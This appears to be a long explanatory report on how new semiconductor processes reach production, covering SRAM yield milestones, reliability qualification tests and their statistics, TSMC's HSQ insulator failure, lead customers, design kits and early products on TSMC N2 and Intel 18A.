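The average delay is about two years, but the longest is nearly twice the shortest. Some of the difference comes from Intel's choice of what to announce. Intel had already shown a working 4 Mb memory on the 65-nanometre process in November 2003, and counting from that chip would make that process's delay 26 months instead of 17.

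Intel's milestones aren't equivalent to TSMC's because Intel announced working chips rather than yields, but its chips were much larger. Its 45-nanometre chip measured 119 square millimetres, about 18 times the area of a 256 Mb array on N2. At 1.6 defects per square centimetre and without repair, only 15% of chips that size would work, which is enough to demonstrate the process but too few for commercial production.

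All five processes reached production, so the table can't show how often a process fails after producing a working SRAM. It does suggest that reaching the first good array sooner would not bring products forward by the same amount, since around two years of other work followed each one.

### Low defect density at 18A

In September 2024, 16 months before Panther Lake went on sale, Intel announced that 18A's defect density (D0) was below 0.40 per square centimetre. By the Poisson formula, a 100-square-millimetre chip would yield at least 67%.

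The published figures don't establish that Intel's 18A had a lower defect density than TSMC's N2. Both processes have a memory density of 38.1 Mb per square millimetre, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025). At 0.40 defects per square centimetre, a 256 Mb array on 18A would yield 97%, while N2's yield was about 90% three months later. But Intel did not explain which defects it counted or which chip it measured. A company can estimate D0 from products after repair, or count only random particles and leave out faults that a particular layout causes.

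Reports about actual chips were much less encouraging. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom had tested wafers from 18A and concluded that the process was not yet ready for high-volume production. In August 2025 Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that about 5% of Panther Lake chips had met Intel's specifications in late 2024, and about 10% by the summer of 2025. One of the sources said that Intel could report a higher yield by including chips that missed some performance targets. David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said the yields were better than that but gave no number.

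If the sources were even roughly right, most of the chips that failed did so for reasons other than the defects counted in Intel's D0. A chip can be free of fatal defects and still run too slowly or leak too much current. Parametric yield is the share of chips that meet the speed and leakage limits, and D0 doesn't include it.

### Faults that an array can miss

An SRAM cell uses the transistors, the contacts and the lowest metal levels, so it hardly tests the upper levels, where long wires carry signals and power across the chip. A weak connection in those upper levels could ruin a processor even if the process has excellent SRAM yield.

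Logic also contains many more shapes than memory. Engineers can tune the masks and the etch until one cell prints almost perfectly, and still find that an unusual arrangement of wires in a customer's design shorts out on every chip. The yield formulas don't apply to such a fault because it is systematic. A processor's yield is zero if it contains even one arrangement that always fails, even when 268 million copies of the memory cell work.

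A memory test can also miss failures caused by heat and supply noise. A large processor can draw hundreds of watts, and its voltage dips when many circuits switch at once. The test runs much cooler and can use a steady supply, so a cell that passes at 0.65 volts may fail in a product when its local voltage briefly drops below that.

A logic test chip like TSMC's catches some of these faults, but it can't contain every pattern customers will draw. TSMC reported in April 2025 that N2's defect density was lower than N3's at the same stage of development. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* links further reductions to the number of wafers a fab makes and the variety of products on them. More wafers reveal rarer defects, and new products can include layouts that no test chip had.

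## Reliability qualification

A chip that passes every test when it leaves the fab can still fail after a year of use. Reliability engineers can't wait ten years to find out how long chips from a new process will last, so they stress samples harder than a customer would, record when the samples fail, and calculate the lifetime in normal use.

### How a working chip wears out

The insulating film under a transistor's gate is so thin that even one volt creates a strong electric field across it. Over time, the field creates defects at random places in the film. Once enough of them line up, current flows straight through and the transistor fails. Engineers call this time-dependent dielectric breakdown. To measure it, they hold test capacitors at several raised voltages and record how long each takes to break down, typically minutes at the highest voltage and days or weeks at the lowest.

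The gate also causes slower damage. When it stays on in a hot chip, the insulator traps charge, and the threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor turns on) drifts. The transistor then carries less current and the circuit slows down. Engineers stress transistors with a raised gate voltage at high temperature for hours to weeks, pausing periodically to measure the drift. Some of the drift disappears soon after the stress stops, so they have to measure quickly. Fast-moving electrons can also damage a transistor while it switches, an effect called hot-carrier injection.

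In the wiring, flowing electrons push metal atoms along with them. This is electromigration. A void opens where the atoms leave, often next to a vertical connection, and the wire's resistance rises until the circuit fails. Black's equation gives the typical lifetime:

lifetime = A / Jⁿ × e^(Q / kT)

Here J is the current density, T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and Q is the activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to move. Engineers find A and n by experiment. If Q is 0.8 electronvolts (eV), heating a wire from 110 to 300 °C shortens its life by a factor of about 3,100, so 100,000 hours become 32, even before engineers raise the current. Tests take days or weeks because engineers need to see many wires fail under several conditions.

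The insulator between neighbouring wires can break down in the same way as the one under the gate. Engineers test it with two interlocking metal combs held at different voltages. These tests usually take hours to weeks, but some have run for years.

SiliconBlue's *iCE65 Family Ultra Low-Power FPGA Device Qualification Report* (2011) reproduces the tests that TSMC ran on its 65-nanometre low-power process. SiliconBlue made programmable chips and was a TSMC customer. In the table, MV means million volts and MA means million amperes. The gate figures are for the fast core transistors.

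| What wears out | Stress | What counts as failure | Required life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate insulator | 8–12 MV/cm at 125 °C | First small breakdown | 10 years at 125 °C |
| Transistor threshold | 6–9 MV/cm at 125 °C | 10% less current | 5 years at 125 °C |
| Copper wires | 1–5 MA/cm² at 300–350 °C | 10% more resistance | 100,000 hours at 110 °C |
| Insulator between wires | 2.5–4 MV/cm at 125 °C | 100 times more leakage | 10 years at 125 °C |

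By the end of the required life, no more than 0.1% of samples may have failed. The process passed every test.

### Test structures and packaged chips

JEDEC, which writes the industry's reliability standards, divides process qualification into two levels. According to its *JEP001-1A*, engineers at Level 1 look for weaknesses in the process itself, using test structures designed to wear out in a particular way. They can probe many of these structures on the wafer, without packaging them. A failure at this level points to a particular material or module.

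Level 2 uses complete circuits. Shauly (2025), in *Introduction to Qualification Plan*, describes the practice at Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, where the circuit is a large SRAM array. Engineers package the chips, operate them at high temperature, and expose samples to humidity and repeated heating and cooling. These tests can reveal problems that tests on separate structures miss, such as a package that bends the chip as it warms up. Customers later qualify their own products with similar tests.

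JEDEC's guideline describes methods but sets no pass or fail values. Shauly says the foundry often finalises the criteria, taking into account the application, typical chip size and layout style. Consumer products commonly need to last 100,000 hours (11.4 years), though many customers accept seven years or even five. Other markets require up to 20 years, so a process can qualify for phones before it qualifies for cars.

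### Nine years in six weeks

The main test of packaged chips is the high-temperature operating life test. The chips run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125 °C or more and at least their maximum rated voltage. The Arrhenius formula gives the number of hours of normal use that each hour of the test represents:

acceleration = e^[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Eₐ is the activation energy of whatever causes the failure, and k is 0.00008617 eV per kelvin. Suppose Eₐ is 0.7 eV and the chip normally runs at 55 °C, which is 328 kelvins. The test temperature is 398 kelvins, so the exponent is

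(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/328 − 1/398) = 4.36

and e^4.36 is about 78. The 1,000 hours in the oven equal about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

That result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Activation energy | Chip normally runs at 55 °C | Chip normally runs at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 8.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.4 eV | 1.4 years | 5 months |

JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) warns that passing the test doesn't necessarily prove a chip will last as long as its application requires. Engineers also need the Level 1 results, because those tests stress samples until they fail from each failure mechanism. They can also raise the voltage during the operating life test, which speeds up insulator breakdown much more than heat alone does.

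### What 231 parts can show

JEDEC's usual plan for this test calls for 77 parts from each of three lots, with no failures allowed among the 231. If a share p of all chips would fail the test, the chance that none of the 231 does is

(1 − p)^231

The probability of seeing no failures is 10% when p, the share of bad chips, is 0.99%. If 1% or more of the chips were bad, the test would have caught at least one about nine times out of ten, so engineers say with 90% confidence that the failing share is no more than about 1%.

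A limit of 1% is loose for a product that sells in the millions. If one chip in 1,000 fails, the process still has a 79% chance of passing, and a customer who ships ten million chips would get 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to 100 failures per million at the same confidence, engineers would need to test about 23,000 parts without a failure. Carmakers ask for more than the usual 231 parts. Shauly gives a minimum of 2,400 for automotive chips, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%, and says more than 5,000 is typical.

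The three lots must not be consecutive, so that the samples capture some of the variation in manufacturing. But if a fault affects one lot in 20, the chance that at least one of the three lots has it is only 14% (1 − 0.95³). Testing more chips from the same lots wouldn't raise that chance.

### How a failure restarts the work

JEDEC requires the samples to come from the same site and the same production process as the chips that customers will buy. The operating life test therefore has to wait until the process is nearly final, and then for wafers to get through the fab. This example assumes 120 days in the fab and two weeks each for packaging and for finding the cause of a failure:

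| Step | Days | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Process the wafers | 120 | 120 |
| Package and test the chips | 14 | 134 |
| Stress them for 1,000 hours | 42 | 176 |
| Find the cause of a failure and choose a fix | 14 | 190 |
| Process, package and stress new samples | 176 | 366 |

One failure at the end of the test extends qualification from six months to a year. Instant analysis would save 14 of the 366 days, and halving the stress time would save 42. Finding the weakness before the first qualification lots started would save 190 days.

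A failure doesn't always cause this much delay. Engineers check the chips at intervals during the test, so they may find a problem after one week instead of six. If the cause is in the packaging or the test equipment, they don't need new wafers. They can also repeat fewer tests after a process change. If they change the insulator between the wires, for example, they may not have to repeat every test of the gate. In Shauly's example, a process grows from 10 to 12 metal levels by adding copies of an existing level. Engineers don't need to repeat the electromigration tests, but they should check whether the extra metal causes other problems, such as bending the wafer.

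### What engineers can test early

Engineers can run most stress tests at the same time on different samples, so each extra test doesn't add another six weeks. They can also start Level 1 tests long before the whole flow works. A short loop with two metal levels is enough to compare insulators between wires, and a wafer with simple capacitors is enough to rank gate insulators. Module teams can use these results to reject a weak material while it is still easy to replace. The results hold only if later changes to the flow don't affect the tested structure, so engineers have to repeat the important tests on the final process.

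TSMC evaluated N2's reliability while it was still setting up the baseline. In its December 2024 paper on N2, TSMC reported that the process had met its wafer-level reliability requirements and passed the 1,000-hour operating life test on the 256 Mb SRAM and the logic test chip. Risk production was already under way, and volume production was still 10 to 12 months away. A shorter life test would probably not have brought volume production forward unless the test had delayed risk production.

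### Why engineers don't simply raise the stress

By the Arrhenius formula, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 300 hours of testing at 150 °C would age chips as much as 1,000 hours at 125 °C and save 29 days. The calculation assumes that chips fail the same way at both temperatures. JEDEC cautions that excessive heat can create voids that wouldn't form in normal use, and that temperatures above 180 °C can suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress moves metal atoms. Hot-carrier damage can be worse in the cold, so the standard includes a separate 1,000-hour low-temperature test.

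Testing at high temperatures can also make a problem look smaller than it is in use. *Analytical Model for Cu Interconnect Lifetimes Under Combined Thermomigration and Electromigration Stress*, a 2025 study from imec, examined copper wires with one end hotter than the other and found that the temperature difference cut their electromigration lifetime by 42% at 300 °C but by about 50% at 100 °C. An engineer who applied the 300 °C loss to wires operating at 100 °C would overestimate their lifetime by about 16% (0.58 / 0.50).

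Raising the voltage saves more time but makes the result depend on the formula that engineers use to extrapolate. Suppose the insulator between two wires typically lasts 5 hours at 4 MV/cm and 100 hours at 3 MV/cm, and the chip will operate at 1 MV/cm. In the "E model", the logarithm of the lifetime rises in a straight line as the field E falls. In the "root-E model", it rises in a straight line as the square root of E falls. Both fit the two measurements perfectly:

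| Field | E model | Root-E model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 MV/cm | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 MV/cm | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 2 MV/cm | 83 days | 146 days |
| 1 MV/cm (normal use) | 4.6 years | 41 years |

The insulator meets a ten-year target under one model but not the other. More tests at high fields would help little, because the models differ most at low fields. Engineers would have to test at 2 MV/cm for several months to tell which model is right.

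Researchers have run such tests for much longer. At imec, Croes, Roussel and colleagues compared insulators over more than three years (*Low field TDDB of BEOL interconnects using >40 months of data*, 2013). At IBM, Liniger, Cohen and Bonilla ran one test for 30 months and another for nine (*Low-field TDDB reliability data to enable accurate lifetime predictions*, 2014). They found that even the root-E model predicted too short a life at low fields. This error is safe for customers, but it could lead a chipmaker to reject a good insulator or space its wires further apart than necessary. These tests are too slow to qualify a node, but their results can justify a better formula for the next one.

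### The insulator that passed at TSMC

TSMC learned around the end of the 1990s that a material can pass qualification and still fail in production. In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, Chiang recalls that TSMC's 0.25-micrometre process insulated its wires with FSG, silicon dioxide with fluorine added to lower capacitance. The fab deposited it from a gas. For the 0.18-micrometre process, engineers switched to HSQ, a liquid they spread over a spinning wafer and then baked. HSQ was cheaper than FSG and left a flatter surface.

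HSQ passed all the reliability criteria in research and development. A problem appeared only after TSMC began volume production. Engineers worked through Christmas and the Western and Chinese New Years to switch back to FSG, and the process came out late. Chiang later learned that Texas Instruments had had the same experience with HSQ.

He thinks mechanical stress caused the fault, because a spun-on film shrinks differently from a deposited one when heated, but says he can't explain it further. The tests may have missed it because the samples were small. A fault that depends on an unusual combination of film thickness, baking and wiring layout might not occur in three lots of a test chip, but would show up among thousands of production wafers. Two companies missed the same fault, so carelessness at TSMC is a less likely explanation.

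The experience shaped TSMC's next major choice of insulator. At 0.13 micrometres, chipmakers were moving to copper wires and wanted an insulator with even lower capacitance. IBM, which had far more experience with copper, chose SiLK, another spun-on material, and TSMC's rival UMC joined IBM's group. Chiang ruled out spun-on materials after 0.18 micrometres ("I wouldn't touch spin-on again") and chose Black Diamond, a carbon-doped film that Applied Materials' machines deposited from a gas.

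SiLK turned out to have reliability problems, and Chiang says TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers with both copper and a low-capacitance insulator. He thinks people began to notice TSMC at that node. He also says the decision was partly luck. SiLK is an organic polymer and chemically quite different from HSQ, so HSQ's failure was weak evidence against SiLK. But TSMC had seen one spun-on film pass its tests and then fail, so it had good reason to put less trust in a passing result for another.

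### Predicting lifetime from shorter tests

Threshold drift is the easiest kind of wear to predict early, because every transistor drifts from the start. If the drift is 10 millivolts after 100 hours and grows in proportion to time raised to the power 0.2, it should be 15.8 millivolts after 1,000 hours. If the exponent is uncertain and lies between 0.18 and 0.22, the prediction ranges only from 15.1 to 16.6 millivolts. An engineer could reasonably stop this test after 100 hours instead of running it to 1,000, which would save more than five weeks.

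Rare failures are harder to predict. If one of the 231 chips has a flaw that will destroy it after 800 hours, testing the other 230 won't reveal it. A model could predict the failure only if the flawed chip behaved differently early on, for example by leaking slightly more current.

Researchers have recently looked for such signs. Yan's *Semantic autoencoder for modeling dielectric lifetime distributions* (2025) combines physics with machine learning to model how manufacturing variations spread out insulator lifetimes. *New loss function for learning dielectric thickness distributions* (2025) describes how to extract the relation between an insulator's thickness and its leakage current. Leakage takes seconds to measure, so fabs could perhaps use this relation to find wafers with dangerously thin insulation. They would still need breakdown tests to learn how thickness affects lifetime in a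 new material.

Other models mainly save computing time. *A Physics-Guided Transformer Framework for Electromigration Analysis in Multi-Segment Interconnects* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts how mechanical stress builds up in wires as atoms move. It is much faster than a conventional solver, which helps engineers check chip designs with many wires. *SMART* (2026) does something similar for ageing transistors in digital circuits. Both depend on knowing how the materials age, which engineers learn from stress tests when a process is new.

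Old processes provide more data to learn from. *A Comparative Analysis of different Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), a master's thesis from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, compares five types of model trained on measurements of hot-carrier damage. The transistors came from 180-nanometre and older processes, so the results provide little evidence about nanosheets.

*Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) is the most direct attempt to improve the tests themselves. In the paper's simulation, an algorithm measured a transistor's threshold drift after each period of stress and then chose the next voltage, current, temperature and duration. It had to produce enough drift to predict lifetime without destroying the transistor through electromigration or insulator breakdown. A fixed level of stress succeeded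 in 22% of runs and destroyed the transistor in the other 78%. The algorithm succeeded in 54% of its last 500 runs.

This result doesn't show that AI can shorten qualification. The algorithm's best test had 119 periods of at least 50 hours each, or more than eight months in total. It also practised on the same simulated device thousands of times, while a real device can break only once. Elhagrasy and colleagues assumed that engineers could directly observe the damage to the wires and insulators, but in real tests engineers have to infer it. The success rate was also sensitive to the device's ageing parameters, and in shorter runs, changing them by 10% moved the rate from 15% to either 83% or zero.

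None of these 2025 and 2026 works reports that a customer or JEDEC has accepted an AI prediction in place of a stress test. The current edition of JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025) is still a baseline set of acceptance tests. But JEDEC does accept shorter tests when engineers understand how the stress speeds up the failure. Its *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats 96 hours at 130 °C and 85% humidity as equal to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C and the same humidity, but only for parts that finish absorbing moisture within 24 hours.

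An AI prediction would need similar evidence. Chipmakers could record a forecast after the first 100 hours of each test and let the test run to 1,000, which would provide that evidence without delaying a node. They would also need forecasts for materials that failed, including some that failed only in volume production, because a model that always predicted a pass would look excellent until another material failed as HSQ did. A customer could accept such evidence before the standard changes, because JEDEC lets suppliers and customers agree on their own sampling plans.

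## Lead customers and the first products

A foundry earns nothing from a qualified process until a customer has a chip ready to make on it, so the foundry recruits lead customers while the process is still changing. These customers are the first to learn whether the process suits a real product.

### What each side gives

A lead customer's chip includes layouts that the foundry's own test vehicles don't contain. If one of these layouts always fails, the foundry can still change a process recipe or forbid the layout.

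A firm contract from the customer also removes some of the foundry's financial risk, because the foundry has to buy machines before it knows how well a node will sell. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a contract worth $16.5 billion that runs to the end of 2033. Elon Musk then identified the customer as Tesla and the product as its AI6 chip, which Samsung will make at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. He said Samsung had also agreed to let Tesla help make the fab more efficient.

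In return, lead customers get early design kits, help from the foundry's engineers and first claim on the wafers. Apple reportedly took most of the initial N2 capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice*. The foundry may also carry some of the yield risk. Customers normally pay by the wafer, so if a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 600 chips, each working chip costs $61 at a yield of 55% and $42 at 80%. The Information reported in 2023 that TSMC charged Apple only for working N3 chips.

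### What changes between PDK 0.5 and 1.0

No standard defines the version numbers of a process design kit, but foundries use them in roughly the same way:

| Version | Design rules | Transistor models | What customers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Drafts from pathfinding | Simulations and targets | Estimate a chip's size and speed |
| 0.5 | Main dimensions settled, many details open | Partly fitted to early wafers | Design test chips and plan the layout |
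| 0.9 | Nearly frozen | Checked against test chips | Lay out the product |
| 1.0 | Frozen, apart from announced corrections | Matched to the baseline process | Run the final checks and tape out for production |

Intel released version 0.5 of the kit for its 14A node early in 2026 and version 0.9 around the start of November. *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) explains that Intel has checked the rules and models on silicon test chips, so customers can begin complex commercial designs while they wait for version 1.0. TSMC's kit for A14 reached version 0.9 in the same month.

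Designers who use an early kit have to leave room for error in its models. Suppose a processor must run at 4 gigahertz, which gives each signal 250 picoseconds to arrive. If real circuits could be 10% slower than the models predict, the designer aims for 227 picoseconds. If they could be only 3% slower, the target is 243. Meeting the tighter target takes larger transistors and more power, and the effort is wasted if the models were right.

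Starting early usually saves time anyway. A team that begins a year before version 0.9 and then loses four months to changed rules is still eight months ahead. Much of its work doesn't depend on the kit. Engineers can decide what the chip should do, describe its logic in code and test that code in simulation before they know how far apart the wires will be.

### Test chips on shared wafers

Some circuits, particularly clock generators and the high-speed links between chips, depend on exact voltages and currents, so a customer has to test them in silicon, on a small test chip, before trusting them. A full set of masks for a leading-edge process costs tens of millions of dollars, so foundries combine test chips from several customers on one set. Intel's *Build with Leading-Edge Manufacturing Process Technologies* advertises one such programme, the Intel Foundry Shuttle.

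An EUV scanner exposes a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A test chip of 25 square millimetres takes up 3% of that, so if the masks cost $30 million, its share of the cost is just under $0.9 million. But shuttles leave on fixed dates. If one leaves every three months and a customer's design is a week late, the results come three months late.

A test chip takes nearly five months to come back: about ten days for masks, 120 days in the fab, and two weeks for packaging and testing. A customer had time for one round of test chips, or two at most, between versions 0.5 and 0.9 of Intel's 14A process design kit.

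### From tape-out to a qualified product

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, Wei said that a product that makes full use of a new node takes two to three years to design. When the design is finished, software checks the layout against the design rules and the intended circuit, and the customer tapes out. Tape-out can happen in stages because the fab needs the masks for the bottom layers first. A customer can hand over the layout of the transistor layers and keep working on the upper wiring for a few more weeks.

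When the first chips come back, engineers check whether they power up and start an operating system, a step called bring-up. They then debug problems such as a logic error that simulation missed or a slow path that limits the speed of the whole chip. Engineers can sometimes test a fix before paying for new masks by using an ion beam to cut or join wires on a single chip.

Most chips need a second attempt. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, 14% of projects succeeded with their first silicon, down from 24% two years earlier. The survey covers chips of all kinds, so the share for leading-edge processors may differ.

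Fixes that reach a chip's lower layers take more time and money. If engineers can correct a mistake by changing only the wiring, they need fewer new masks and can finish wafers that the fab has held back with the transistors already built. The example below, in days, uses the mask, wafer and packaging times given above. The other figures are invented but plausible, and the held wafers are halfway through the flow.

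| | No redesign | New wiring only | New transistors and wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks, wafers and packaging | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Bring-up and debugging | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct the design | – | 14 | 42 |
| New masks, wafers and packaging | – | 84 | 144 |
| Check the correction | – | 30 | 60 |
| Product qualification | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 294 | 422 | 540 |

The total is therefore about 10 months without a redesign, 14 with new wiring and 18 with a full redesign.

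Product qualification puts the customer's own chip through stress tests like those used for the process. Engineers also run the chip at the extremes of its voltage and temperature range, using wafers that the fab has deliberately made slightly too fast or too slow. System makers then test it in their own machines, with their own memory and software. These system tests can overlap with production. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), Meta was validating Venice, AMD's new server processor, in its laboratories in July 2026. AMD had announced two months earlier that production was ramping up.

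### Four first products

The table gives dates for four of the earliest chips on their processes. The dates come mainly from company announcements, in which companies usually report that something has happened without saying when. MediaTek is a Taiwanese designer of phone chips, and Samsung designed the Exynos 2600 for its own phones.

| Chip and process | Tape-out | First working silicon | Production | Shipping |
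|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice, TSMC N2 | Before April 2025 | By 14 April 2025 | Ramping by 21 May 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| MediaTek phone chip, TSMC 2 nm | By September 2025 | Not announced | Planned for late 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Intel Panther Lake, 18A | Between February and August 2024 | By 6 August 2024 | Second half of 2025 | January 2026 |
| Samsung Exynos 2600, Samsung 2 nm | Not announced | Not announced | By December 2025 | March 2026, in the Galaxy S26 |

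Venice and Panther Lake took about equally long to reach the market after their makers announced working silicon, though for different reasons. Venice shipped about 15 to 17 months after AMD's announcement, and Panther Lake went on sale almost 18 months after Intel's.

Panther Lake had to wait for the process to mature. It booted operating systems less than two quarters after tape-out, and in December 2024 Intel said that eight customers had powered on samples, so the design was evidently sound enough to use. But if the yields Reuters reported, which Intel disputed, were even roughly right, far too few chips met the specifications to supply a laptop processor that sells in the millions.

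AMD's Venice probably taped out around the end of 2024, if its first wafers took the usual four months. When AMD announced working silicon in April 2025, it already planned to launch in 2026. In November 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the silicon was in the lab and performing well (Wccftech, 2025). TSMC had N2 in volume production by the end of that year, but AMD (2026) did not announce the production ramp until May. The process was therefore ready five to eight months before the product.

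Some of that gap probably went to validating a new server platform with faster memory and a new generation of input and output links. AMD may also have had to wait for wafers, if Apple took most of them. Tom's Hardware points out that server chips are larger and more complex than phone chips, which makes them harder to get through yield qualification on a new process, although AMD reduces this problem by splitting the processor into several smaller dies. Any of these explanations fits the dates better than a delay in the process itself.

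Servers reach customers some time after the chip ships. On AMD's November 2026 earnings call, Su said the first systems from server makers were due in the fourth quarter and cloud companies would rent out Venice machines from early 2027 (Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She counted more than 240 server designs from AMD's partners, and each needs its own testing. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, adds that the full range won't ship until 2027. So a company that rents its servers will get Venice nearly two years after AMD had it working.

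For MediaTek, too, the product's schedule rather than the process determined when its N2 chip would be ready. MediaTek announced the chip's tape-out only weeks before N2 entered volume production, and a chip needs most of a year after tape-out even if nothing goes wrong.

Samsung launches a new Galaxy S phone early each year, and the Exynos 2600 had to be ready for the Galaxy S26. Samsung also sold S26 phones with a Qualcomm processor, so it could have launched on time even with few working Exynos chips. The launch is therefore weak evidence of how mature the process was. Tesla's AI6 will be a harder test, because Tesla, as an outside customer, can take its next chip to another foundry.

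### Choosing an early lead customer

Phone makers are attractive lead customers because they buy tens of millions of small chips, and a small chip can have an acceptable yield while defect density is still high. But they launch phones on a rigid schedule. Suppose a phone goes on sale in September and its maker needs the first processors in June. With four months in the fab and one for packaging and testing, the first production wafers have to start by January. N2 production started in the fourth quarter of 2025, in time for a phone launched in September 2026.

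When a customer launches its product in the same month every year, a small delay in a new node can delay the first product that uses it by a whole year. TSMC announced volume production of N3 at the end of December 2022, too late for that year's iPhones, and the first iPhone with an N3 chip went on sale in September 2023. Starting production a few months earlier may not help such a customer. If TSMC's A14 node starts in July 2028 instead of December, the first September phone that can use it is still the one in 2029. A server company with no fixed launch month could use the extra five months.

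The other danger is that the process suits one customer too well. Most of the early output of TSMC's N3 process went to Apple. Many other customers waited for N3E, a version that needed fewer EUV exposures and entered volume production about a year later. Its design rules were incompatible with those of N3, so a company couldn't reuse a finished N3 layout. Apple's needs may have had little to do with the decision to make N3E, since cost and yield were good reasons anyway, but the first version of the node still served few companies.

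On balance, an early lead customer is worth having, because a foundry can only find some faults by making a real product, and finding them is cheaper before other customers have designed around them. Two lead customers with different chips are better than one. A phone processor and a server processor test the process on different layouts, and a delay to one product doesn't leave the foundry without orders. TSMC had two for N2. It called AMD a lead customer for high-performance computing, while most of the first wafers reportedly went to Apple.

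### A14 and 14A customers in late 2026

TSMC has more customers involved in A14 than it had in N2 at the same stage. Their tape-outs, probably of test chips, were ahead of schedule in July. AMD is reportedly considering A14 for its Zen 7 server processors, according to Design & Reuse.

Customers who don't want to take the risk can choose N2U, a last refinement of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. TSMC plans to introduce it in 2028, the year A14 enters production. Design & Reuse puts its performance gain over N2P at about 4% at the same power, compared with up to 14% for A14. But N2U is compatible with N2P designs, so customers can adopt it without much rework. TSMC keeps the order either way, so it can let cautious customers wait.

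Intel needs customers for 14A more urgently. In July, Shilov's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026) reported that the node was on track to ramp in 2028. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) listed eight large companies that were reportedly evaluating it. Intel had told investors in January to expect firm decisions between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027.

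A customer's evaluation of a process is a weak signal that it will place an order. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it had chosen Intel's 18A for a chip design, and Intel announced a planned Amazon chip on the process that September. Yet Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference on 18 November 2026 that "we just signed the first customer" (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Tan didn't name the company, but it will use 18A-P, the improved version of the process, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026). If Tan meant the first binding order, it came nearly three years after Microsoft's announcement and ten months after Panther Lake went on sale.

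### A foundry without large outside customers

Intel's own processor business gives its foundry a high-volume lead customer, so the foundry can find defects and raise yield without outside customers, but it gets much less practice with other companies' layouts. Intel's engineers can also settle an unclear design rule by asking a colleague, while an outside customer depends on the design kit being complete. Companies that sell ready-made circuit blocks have little reason to adapt them to a process with few buyers, and the lack of blocks deters new buyers.

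The greater problem is money. Intel warned in a July 2025 quarterly filing that it might pause or cancel 14A if it failed to win a significant outside customer, because its own products might not justify the cost. Without firm orders, a chipmaker also struggles to judge how much capacity to build. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

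Customers want to see a proven process and reserved capacity before they commit. Tan's first signing helps, but a company that starts a design now won't have a product for years. Until then, the 14A chips that outsiders can inspect will mostly be test chips and Intel's own.

### When faster chip design helps

Chip designers are already adopting AI widely. In July 2026 AMD said it would use Anthropic's Claude models across its engineering and product development teams. How much AI speeds up the arrival of a node's first product depends on what is delaying that product.

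This example starts when a customer receives version 0.9 of the kit. The remaining design work takes 12 months, and getting from tape-out to a qualified product takes 10, 14 or 18 months, as in the earlier table. The foundry can't begin volume production before month 24.

| | Product ready | Launch | Launch if design takes 6 months | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redesign | Month 22 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 |
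| New wiring only | Month 26 | Month 26 | Month 24 | 2 months |
| New transistors and wiring | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 24 | 6 months |

Halving the design time helps only when the product would otherwise be late. In the last row, finding the mistake before tape-out would save the same six months without speeding up the design. AI that tests a chip's logic more thoroughly could therefore be worth as much to a lead customer as AI that draws the layout quickly.

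The real cases vary in the same way. A faster design team couldn't have brought Panther Lake forward, because the design already worked and the process yielded too few good chips. Rapidus reportedly delayed its high-performance chips because its design kit was late, and customers can't finish a layout without one. Of the three, Venice is the most likely to have gained from faster design, but its production ramp could have moved forward by at most five to eight months, to the start of N2 volume production, and only if TSMC had had wafers to spare.

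Faster design also helps when the process sets the launch date. A customer who needs six months for layout instead of 12 can start later, when the design rules are less likely to change and the models need less margin. The chip launches on the same date but can be smaller or use less power.

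## From risk production to volume

In risk production, a fab can run each layer on one or two machines that the development engineers know well. To supply a phone maker, the fab needs many copies of each machine, and a wafer may pass through any copy. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) found in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* that a volume fab ran up to ten times as many wafers as a development fab. At that rate, engineers may have to change how they calibrate and maintain the machines, even if the recipes are sound.

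### Matching machines

Two chambers that run the same recipe give slightly different results. Suppose the width of a line varies within each chamber with a standard deviation of 0.5 nanometres, and the chambers' averages vary with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation across the whole fab is then √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 nanometres. If the width must stay within 1.5 nanometres of its target, 3.4% of wafers fall outside the limits, compared with 0.3% if every chamber had an average exactly on target.

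Identifying the faulty chamber is also hard. Five critical steps with eight chambers each give a wafer 8⁵ = 32,768 possible routes. Engineers look for a chamber that appears in the histories of bad wafers more often than chance would explain, which takes hundreds or thousands of wafers. A volume fab has that many, and it also sees rare faults sooner. If a fault affects one wafer in 1,000, a development line that finishes 500 wafers a week sees it about once every two weeks, and a fab that finishes 5,000 sees it five times a week.

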